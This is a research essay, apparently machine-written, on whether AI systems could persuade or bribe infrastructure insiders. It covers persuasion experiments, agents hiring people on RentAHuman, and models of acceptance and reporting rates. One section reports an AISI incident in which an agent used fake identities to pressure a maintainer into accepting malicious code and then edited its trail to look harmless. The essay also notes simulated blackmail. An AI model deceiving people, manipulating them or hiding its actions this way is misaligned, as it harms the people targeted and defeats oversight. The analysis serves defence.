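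Still, the experiment shows that an AI built on 2025 models could keep up a conversation for a week without most people realizing it was an AI. Asking it outright would not have helped much. Gressel and colleagues gave three companies' models the same instructions as in the experiment and asked them questions such as "Are you an AI?" a total of 300 times. None of the replies disclosed that they came from an AI.

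But once the volunteers learned that one partner had been an AI, 20 of the 22 correctly identified which one. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight. It also means that the messages contained enough clues to tell the two apart, and people who knew beforehand that a new online friend could be an AI might have noticed those clues sooner. An employer could give its control-room staff that warning at almost no cost.

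Gressel and colleagues also interviewed 145 people who had worked inside scam operations, most of whom had been trafficked. At one site in Myanmar, 87% of the staff made first contact with victims and built trust, and senior specialists then took over to ask for large sums. All 34 people interviewed about AI from late 2024 onwards said that workers used it every day, mainly to translate messages, polish them and draft replies. None described an AI running a whole relationship, and insiders said trafficked workers were still cheaper than AI.

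These organisations have a strong incentive to automate and long experience of persuading strangers to do foolish things, yet they leave the decisive request to their best people. Their practice may be out of date, because models have improved and prices have fallen since those interviews. But their caution suggests that making the decisive request is harder than keeping up a week of pleasant conversation.

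### Following a machine's advice to cheat

In *Corrupted by Algorithms?* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2023), participants had a chance to lie for money, which is dishonest and so closer to bribery than installing an app or giving to charity. Some participants first read advice that encouraged dishonesty, written by either an AI or a person.

Advice to be dishonest increased dishonest behaviour by about 15% compared with no advice, and the AI's advice worked as well as the human's. Telling participants whether the advice came from an AI or a human made no difference. Advice to be honest had no significant effect. Deer, Krishna and Zhang (2025), in *Replication Report*, reran the analysis on the original data and got the same results. That makes a calculation error unlikely, but they did not test new participants.

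People seem to treat a machine's orders differently from its advice. In four experiments with 1,701 participants, Lanz, Briker and Gerpott found that people followed unethical instructions more closely when they came from a human supervisor than from an AI one (*Employees Adhere More to Unethical Instructions from Human Than AI Supervisors*). In the first experiment, participants played a human resources officer recommending a pay cut for a single parent who earned $38,500. A supervisor, either a person or a computer program, told them to cut the salary by $4,151 because single parents take more days off. Participants followed this instruction more closely when it came from the person.

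These results can be reconciled if bad advice gives people an excuse for something they already wanted to do, while an order depends on the authority of whoever gives it. A recruiter has no authority over an operator, so his offer is more like advice. An AI that hides what it is would avoid the problem.

A small Polish experiment found no such difference between human and machine orders. It was based on the psychologist Stanley Milgram's experiments, in which he told people to give what they believed were electric shocks. Science in Poland reports that 90% of participants pressed all ten buttons, whether a person or a robot gave the instructions. Two people in each group refused, so each group had about 20 members, enough to detect only a large difference. Participants may also have trusted the scientists not to let anyone get hurt, while an operator has no such assurance from a stranger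 who asks them to open a breaker.

AI systems can also change what people consider wrong. *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025) describes research in which ChatGPT advised people that one person should be sacrificed to save five, and most of them then said they agreed. For *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), researchers had a chatbot pose as a neutral ethics coach and discuss an immoral event with each participant for five minutes. They instructed it to push the participant's rating of the event up or down without revealing the direction. According to the paper's title, the changes lasted.

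An AI might therefore make taking a bribe seem a little less wrong. That would help an attacker recruit an employee whose only objection is moral, but not one who mainly fears prison. Nobody in these experiments risked a job or a criminal record.

Other research has tested the reverse situation, in which people direct the AI, to see whether they cheat more when a machine does it for them. The Max Planck Society's *Artificial Intelligence promotes dishonesty* describes experiments in which people delegated a task to an AI and could profit if it lied. Only about 75% behaved honestly even when they had to spell out the AI's rules, and more cheated when they could give it a vague goal. One participant, quoted by Scientific American, told the AI to do what it thought right, then added, "if I could earn a bit more I would not be too sad". AI models were also far more likely than human helpers to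 carry out a plainly dishonest instruction.

One of the researchers, Zoe Rahwan, says that AI creates "a convenient moral distance between people and their actions". That distance may matter more for recruiters than for employees. Someone who would never offer a bribe himself might tell an AI to get into a company's network and not ask how. AI could then lead to more bribes being offered, even if employees were no more willing to take them than before.

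### Who pays when an AI hires someone

AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by using other software, already have a way to hire people. The website RentAHuman.ai opened in February 2026, and workers listed their skills and location there so that agents could find them. One early task offered $100 for holding up a sign saying that an AI had paid for it, and another $5 for photographs. The Decoder, a technology news site, thought the website was probably a joke.

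For *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) collected all 303 tasks visible on the site on 20 February. People had posted 204 through the ordinary web page. The other 99 came through software, 47 by a connection designed for AI agents and 52 by a key that any program can use. One of the agent accounts had the name of a coding assistant and was outsourcing parts of its work, and another requested an urgent delivery.

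Mehta and Deshkumar acknowledge that a person could have been behind any of these accounts. The workers had even less information, since the site listed the poster's type as "human" on all 99 of these tasks.

The typical task paid $25, and the 303 tasks attracted 50,953 applications for 12,049 places, or about four for each. Mehta and Deshkumar classed about one in six tasks as a security concern, including fraudulent accounts, impersonation and fake activity on social media. The application figures cover all the tasks together, so they don't show how popular the dishonest ones were.

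An AI agent can't be a party to a contract because it has no legal identity. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026), a legal commentary, argues that the contract must belong to the agent's developer, the owner of the account or the website. RentAHuman pays in stablecoins, which somebody must first put into the account. Neither The Decoder nor Mehta and Deshkumar identify an agent that paid with its own money.

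An AI agent's lack of a legal identity would matter less for a bribe than for an honest job, because no court would enforce a human's promise to pay a bribe either. Getting the money would be harder. The agent would need an owner who approved of the bribe, or would have to spend or steal funds without approval. Most owners would notice a missing $500,000 much sooner than a missing $25. That might rule out an offer like the one at Tesla, but perhaps not the roughly $2,700 that Roque received for access to Brazil's payment system.

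An agent could also offer favours that cost its owner very little, such as help with a job application or a side business. A lonely employee on night shifts may even value the agent's company, judging by the volunteer who found his AI partner almost addictive. It is not known whether people would commit a crime in return for such favours.

### Would an employee trust an AI to pay?

Workers on RentAHuman had reason to doubt they would be paid. Of the 37 tasks marked as completed, 35 showed no worker as hired. Mehta and Deshkumar think some posters may be collecting the work and then disappearing. One of them tested this by applying for a task to follow an Instagram page, following it and sending a screenshot as proof. The poster never accepted the application or paid.

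That was a single attempt at a trivial task, and some of the 35 posters may have changed their minds before anyone did anything. But the site advertises escrow, and this didn't protect a worker whom the poster had not formally accepted. Only about 295 of the 12,049 places had been filled at all. (Mehta and Deshkumar at one point describe these as 295 of the 303 tasks, which can't be right, because 168 tasks were still open.)

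An AI making a secret offer would face the same dispute that Kriuchkov's group never settled with the Tesla employee, over whether the payment or the work comes first. If the AI paid afterwards, the employee would have to trust a recruiter that can change its name at any time. Much the same is true of a human stranger online, and the Leyton arsonists worked for paymasters they had never met.

It is less clear how the employee would respond if he knew he was dealing with an AI. In Leib and colleagues' experiment, people took bad advice just as readily when they knew it came from an AI, and Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling a message as AI-written did not make it less persuasive. Lanz and colleagues, however, found that people were less obedient to a machine than to a person. None of these studies required participants to rely on an AI's promise of money.

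An employee might see some advantage in an AI recruiter, since a human one might get drunk and boast about him. But the AI may leave a complete record of their conversation, which its owner or the company that supplies the model could hand to the police. A careful employee might worry more about that record than about what a human accomplice would remember.

### The maintainer who refused

In July 2026 an AI agent tried to get a real person to approve malicious software, though nobody had told it to involve outsiders. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a hacking exercise that the institute ran on a simulated network, in which several AI models had access to the open internet. The agent, which ran on Anthropic's Mythos 5 model, proposed a change containing malicious code to a public software project.

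Such projects have maintainers, who decide which changes to accept. The agent researched them, created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve its change. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the change. The agent also messaged other people to try to persuade them, or their AI coding tools, to run malicious code. AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

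A maintainer has authority over a system that other people rely on, so the AI was approaching an insider. But it tried to deceive him rather than make him an offer, and AISI does not mention any payment. His refusal shows that he spotted bad code, but it is not evidence that he would have turned down a bribe.

The incident is better evidence about the agent than about the maintainer. The agent deceived people on its own because that seemed a way to finish its task. AISI had deliberately switched off safety filters that public users can't remove, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed. AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 of them by Mythos 5, in only ten of 122 runs with seven models. Investigators are still unsure how far the agent understood that it was dealing with real people.

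AISI learned of all this when its security staff noticed suspicious network traffic, so the agent might have continued longer if it had contacted people by a more ordinary route. AISI says it had never seen an agent try to manipulate real people in this way.

AI models under pressure in simulations have also blackmailed fictional employees, but those tests don't show how a real employee would respond.

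None of these incidents involved an AI bribing an infrastructure employee. The closest cases are the agent that pressured the maintainer but offered no money, and the accounts on RentAHuman that offered money to people who had signed up for odd jobs. An employee who accepted a bribe offered by message might not know that an AI had sent it, so such a case could look like ordinary corruption.

### How easily could an AI find helpers?

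Mehta and Deshkumar argue that sites like RentAHuman remove an obstacle that security planners have long relied on. Attackers who needed an accomplice used to have to look on criminal forums, in encrypted chats or in person, which took time and effort. Software can now automatically post a job to workers in dozens of countries, with a payment system attached. The workers see only their own task, so they may never learn what it is for. Hackenburg and colleagues similarly argue that scams and propaganda have been limited by a shortage of people to carry them out.

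This is convincing for tasks that almost anyone can do. The 50,953 applications suggest that an AI could easily find someone to take a photograph or deliver a parcel, and Iran's handlers found Israelis willing to do similar errands for small sums. It is much less convincing for infrastructure insiders, because a power station has few operators, they haven't advertised themselves for hire, and one who stops a pump almost certainly knows what he is doing. If a worker doesn't know the purpose of his task, he has been deceived rather than bribed or persuaded to help an attacker.

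Attackers also risk exposure. Mehta and Deshkumar wrote seven simple rules for spotting suspicious tasks, which flagged 52 of the 303 with only one false alarm. They wrote the rules after reading and classifying the same tasks, so the rules would probably do worse on new ones. Even so, a website that wanted to keep criminals out could make it difficult to advertise openly. A private message avoids such screening, but the employee may report it. At MITRE, three reports were enough to uncover an email sent to 57 people.

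Hackenburg and colleagues add that an AI has to reach people before it can persuade them. Messaging services and other platforms check who their users are, and may check more strictly as AI improves. People may also learn to dismiss arguments they recognise as AI-written, although the research on labels gives little sign of this so far. These barriers would slow an AI with no accounts or contacts more than one working for a criminal group that already has both.

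The inference from donating to sabotage is the hardest to defend. A participant who gave Save the Children an extra 15 pence lost almost nothing and could feel good about it, whereas an operator who cut off his neighbours' water would risk prison. Selling a login falls in between, and the telecom cases show that some employees will do it for a stranger without an AI's help.

That an AI raised three times as much for charity therefore doesn't show that three times as many employees would accept its offer as would accept a human recruiter's. A better persuader could win over many employees if most refuse because they haven't heard a good enough argument, but the AI may do no better than Kriuchkov did if they refuse because they are afraid of being caught or would never hurt their own town.

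## What the rates imply for a recruiter who makes many approaches

An AI that can write to a thousand employees as easily as to one may not need to be more persuasive than Kriuchkov. If one employee in a hundred would accept, it could keep asking until someone did. But each approach also gives someone a chance to report it, so whether persistence works depends on how the acceptance rate compares with the reporting rate.

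### One employee at a time

Suppose each approach ends in one of three ways. The employee agrees and acts, with probability *p*, or reports the approach, with probability *r*, or does neither, in which case the recruiter tries somebody else. The recruiter wins with the first acceptance and loses with the first report. Let *W* be his chance of winning. Either the first employee accepts, or he stays silent and the recruiter is back where he started:

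*W* = *p* + (1 − *p* − *r*)*W*

Solving this gives:

*W* = *p* / (*p* + *r*)

Nobody has measured *p* for a bribe, so I use 1% as an illustration. For *r*, the upper limit from MITRE's LinkedIn experiment was 39%, while the real recruitment emails Massey describes had a reporting rate of 5%. The recruiter's chance is then 2.5% at the higher reporting rate and about 17% at the lower one.

A two-person rule may force a recruiter to find two helpers. If he has to win over both before anyone reports him, his chance of success is *W*², where *W* is his chance of winning over one helper before being reported. For the two values of *W*, that is about 0.06% and 2.8%.

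| Acceptance rate (*p*) | One helper, *r* = 39% | One helper, *r* = 5% | Two helpers, *r* = 39% | Two helpers, *r* = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 2% | 0.0007% | 0.04% |
| 1% | 2.5% | 17% | 0.06% | 2.8% |
| 5% | 11% | 50% | 1.3% | 25% |

Uncertainty about *p* matters at least as much as uncertainty about *r*. With a reporting rate of 5%, the chance of finding one helper could be 2% or 50%, depending on *p*, which nobody knows.

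Employers gain most from encouraging reports where few employees make them. If *p* is 1%, raising the reporting rate from 5% to 10% cuts the recruiter's chance from 17% to 9%. The practice sessions that Caputo and colleagues tested raised reporting from 31.0% to 54.7%, which would cut the recruiter's chance from 3.1% to 1.8%.

### A hundred employees at once

A recruiter who contacts 100 employees at the same time has a 63% chance of at least one acceptance if *p* is 1%. He can expect 39 reports at the higher reporting rate and five at the lower one. Even at the lower rate, the chance of at least one report is 99.4%, and the chance that somebody accepts while nobody reports is 0.4%.

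The outcome therefore depends on whether the employer acts before the recruit does. If the employer stops a recruit in time nine times out of ten, the recruiter's chance falls from 63% to about 6%.

The time an employer has to respond depends on the task. Kriuchkov's group said it needed 10 to 12 days to prepare its malware, and the FBI was recording him four days after his offer. An employee who hands over a password and a login code can finish in minutes, before a colleague reports the approach. The employer can still respond to the first report without knowing who accepted, for example by temporarily requiring a second person to approve remote access.

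The recruiter also can't be sure who has really accepted. The Tesla employee reported the offer and then kept negotiating. Suppose one in ten of those who report does the same. At a reporting rate of 39%, about 80% of the people who seemed to agree would be working with investigators, and at 5%, a third would be.

### Relaxing the assumptions

The calculation treats all employees alike, but a recruiter may look for people in debt or with a grievance. If doing so tripled the acceptance rate to 3%, his chance of finding one helper would rise to about 7% at the higher reporting rate and 38% at the lower one. Employees with a grievance may also be less likely to report the approach, which would raise his chance further.

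A grievance is probably the better sign. Security Magazine reports that revenge was the most common motive in insider attacks on critical infrastructure, usually after something had gone wrong for the employee at work. Many of those employees may not have needed a recruiter, though, just as Boden didn't. Debt looks less useful, since Jaros and colleagues found few signs of it among people who stole from the US military. MITRE (2026) lists research on indicators of "Psychological Financial Strain (not Debt)", but an outsider would find such strain harder to see than an unpaid loan.

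Employees also don't decide independently, especially if the first recruit brings in the second, as at AT&T. Suppose a colleague recruited this way has a 20% chance of accepting and a 10% chance of reporting the approach. The chance of getting two helpers would then rise from 0.06% to about 1.7%, or from 2.8% to about 11%. A two-person rule therefore protects much less if the first recruit can choose the second.

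Reports may not stop the recruiter, either. According to the Department of Justice, the judge who sentenced Fahd noted that Fahd had continued even after he knew law enforcement was investigating. A recruiter abroad can also move on to another company if the first one doesn't share its report. With *p* at 1%, he would need to try about 28 companies for a 50% chance that someone accepts at the higher reporting rate, and about four at the lower one. Either way, he would have to approach roughly 70 employees, because unshared reports make him change companies without changing how many people he has to ask.

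A recruiter who is reported at one company can move on to another, so sharing reports between companies could matter as much as getting employees to make them. Tesla went to the FBI at once, and the U.S. Department of Justice used the case to urge other companies to come forward. Moving on is of little use to a saboteur who wants to cut off one particular town, because the saboteur needs someone at that town's utility.

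Some recruits take the money and do nothing, as Kriuchkov feared the Tesla employee might. If half of those who agree never act, an agreement rate of 1% means an acceptance rate of 0.5%. The recruiter's chance of getting what he wants before someone reports him then falls to about 1.3% or 9%. If he pays in advance, he pays an average of two recruits for each one who acts.

The result would change most if employees didn't know what they were helping with. Suppose 10% would do an innocent-looking favour and only 1% would report the request. The recruiter would then have a 91% chance of getting help before being reported. But this figure would mostly measure deception, and the approach works only for tasks that look harmless. Even a bribed employee can miss harm that is clear to the recruiter, as may have happened with Roque in Brazil. According to the security company Bitdefender, the thieves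 offered him another $1,850 to help carry out commands. An operator asked to stop a pump would be much less likely to misunderstand the request.

### What recruiters offered and what they paid

A recruiter who approaches many people also needs to know how much an acceptance will cost. The known cases are a poor guide to this unless the amounts promised are separated from the amounts paid.

| Case | Offered or promised | Paid | Source |
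|---|---|---|---|
| American Superconductor | $1.7 million and a job | $20,000 | National Insider Threat Task Force |
| Tesla | $500,000, then $1 million | Nothing | U.S. Department of Justice |
| AT&T phone unlocking | "Significant sums" | $428,500 to one employee over five years (alleged) | Department of Justice |
| AT&T SIM swaps, Portland | Unknown | Typically $1,000–$2,000 per swap, possibly shared | Townhall |
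| C&M Software, Brazil | $1,850 for the second task; first offer unknown | About $2,700 in total | Greig; Bitdefender |
| DemonWare emails | $1 million, or 40% of the ransom | Nothing | Hassold |
| Medusa's offer to a BBC reporter | 15%, then 25%, of the ransom | Nothing | Tidy |
| Leyton arson (Earl was not an insider) | £9,000 | €5,000, by his own account | BBC; Central Criminal Court |

Neither of the two $1 million offers led to a payment, partly because the Tesla employee was working with the FBI and a security firm had invented the "employee" who answered the DemonWare email. The insiders who were paid mostly received modest sums for particular jobs, and the large total at AT&T built up over five years. A recruiter therefore may not need a million dollars, and finding a willing employee could cost more than bribing him. If *p* is 1% and each approach costs $100 in time and effort, the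 recruiter spends an average of $10,000 on approaches for each acceptance, nearly four times what Roque received.

### Published models of bribery and collusion

*Managing the Weakest Link* (Laszka, Johnson and colleagues, 2013) presents the closest published model. A manager, Alice, has to share a valuable secret with some of her employees, and a spy, Eve, can try to bribe one of them. Eve knows how likely each employee is to accept a bribe of a given size, but not the employee's actual price or who knows the secret. If she offers too little or picks someone who doesn't know the secret, she loses the bribe.

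Suppose the secret is worth $1 million to Eve, and Alice shares it with randomly chosen members of a staff of 20. Nobody would hold out for more than $200,000. If three people know the secret, a $200,000 bribe has a 15% chance of buying it. The attempt is worth $150,000 on average, so Eve does better to stay at home. If five people know, it is worth $250,000 and she should try. When every price between an employee's minimum and maximum is equally likely, Alice is safe as long as:

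number who know the secret < (sum of employees' maximum prices) / (value of the secret)

In this example the limit is four. When Alice can't keep the number that low, she should sometimes choose less trustworthy employees. If she always chose the most trusted ones, Eve would know whom to bribe. A utility might apply the same idea by randomly rotating who can approve dangerous commands, though a small control room has few people to rotate.

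Eve approaches only one person, and no employee reports her. Laszka and colleagues leave the trade-off between trying more people and risking discovery to future work. Because Eve has a single chance, she does best by offering the full $200,000. A recruiter with many targets can instead offer little and wait for someone who will accept it, which may explain why phone-company staff received text messages offering $300.

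Other models make different assumptions about the insider or the attack. *BG-FlipIn* (2025) adds an insider to a game in which an attacker and a defender compete for control of a resource. It leaves out revenge as irrational and hard to model, which is a serious omission for infrastructure if revenge is the most common motive there. *Insider threat modeling* (2019) criticises an earlier game in which each side fully knows the other's beliefs and preferences, which would let a recruiter avoid ever approaching the wrong employee.

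For nuclear plants, *Nuclear Security Risk Evaluation Using Adversary Pathway Analysis Methodology* calculates the risk from insiders and outsiders working together as:

risk = *P*<sub>A</sub> × (1 − *P*<sub>I</sub> × *P*<sub>N</sub>) × *C*

Here *P*<sub>A</sub> is the probability of an attack, *P*<sub>I</sub> the probability of interrupting it, *P*<sub>N</sub> the probability of then neutralising the attackers, and *C* the consequences. The user has to supply *P*<sub>A</sub>. A model of recruitment could help estimate it, but if *p* is a guess, the resulting estimate of *P*<sub>A</sub> will be too.

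Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, estimates from three exposed scandals that each person who knows a secret has between about a 4 in a million and a 2.5 in 10,000 chance of giving it away each year. His later correction to the equations affects only groups that change in size. Even at the higher rate, a constant group of ten bribed employees would have only about a 1% chance of a leak in five years.

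Grimes's figures probably understate the risk to a recruiter, because he deliberately chose low estimates and left out discovery by people outside the conspiracy, such as the AT&T engineers who noticed Fahd's scheme. He also counts only people who are already keeping the secret, but a recruiter may be in greater danger from those who refuse to join. At a reporting rate of 5%, asking ten employees carries a 40% chance that at least one will report the recruiter.

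### What an AI recruiter would change

Kriuchkov spent 25 days in the United States trying to recruit one employee. At that pace, approaching 100 employees one after another would take nearly seven years. An AI could hold 100 conversations at once, and the cost of each would hardly matter. It could also wait months for an answer or stay in touch until an employee's circumstances changed.

Recruiters have pursued several targets at once before. Kriuchkov said his group was working on other projects at the same time and would drop Tesla if it couldn't reach an agreement. An AI could approach employees at far more companies, including ones too small to justify a recruiter's airfare. If those companies don't share reports, having more targets helps the recruiter even if nobody becomes easier to persuade.

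An AI would not necessarily change *p* or *r*, though its skill at persuasion might raise *p* and employees' distrust of unsolicited messages might raise *r*. It would still have to find the money and convince the employee that he would be paid. Mass messages are also easier to link to one another, as MITRE's security staff found, although searching for related messages works less well if every message is different.

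An AI also cannot create more operators. If a recruiter approached the 20 operators in a control room one at a time, with *p* at 1% and *r* at 5%, there would be a 29% chance that none of them accepted or reported the offer. The chance of an acceptance before a report would be about 12%, compared with 17% if the supply of operators were unlimited. An AI could go back to those who had ignored it, but they would probably be less likely than new people to accept, and each would have another chance to report it.
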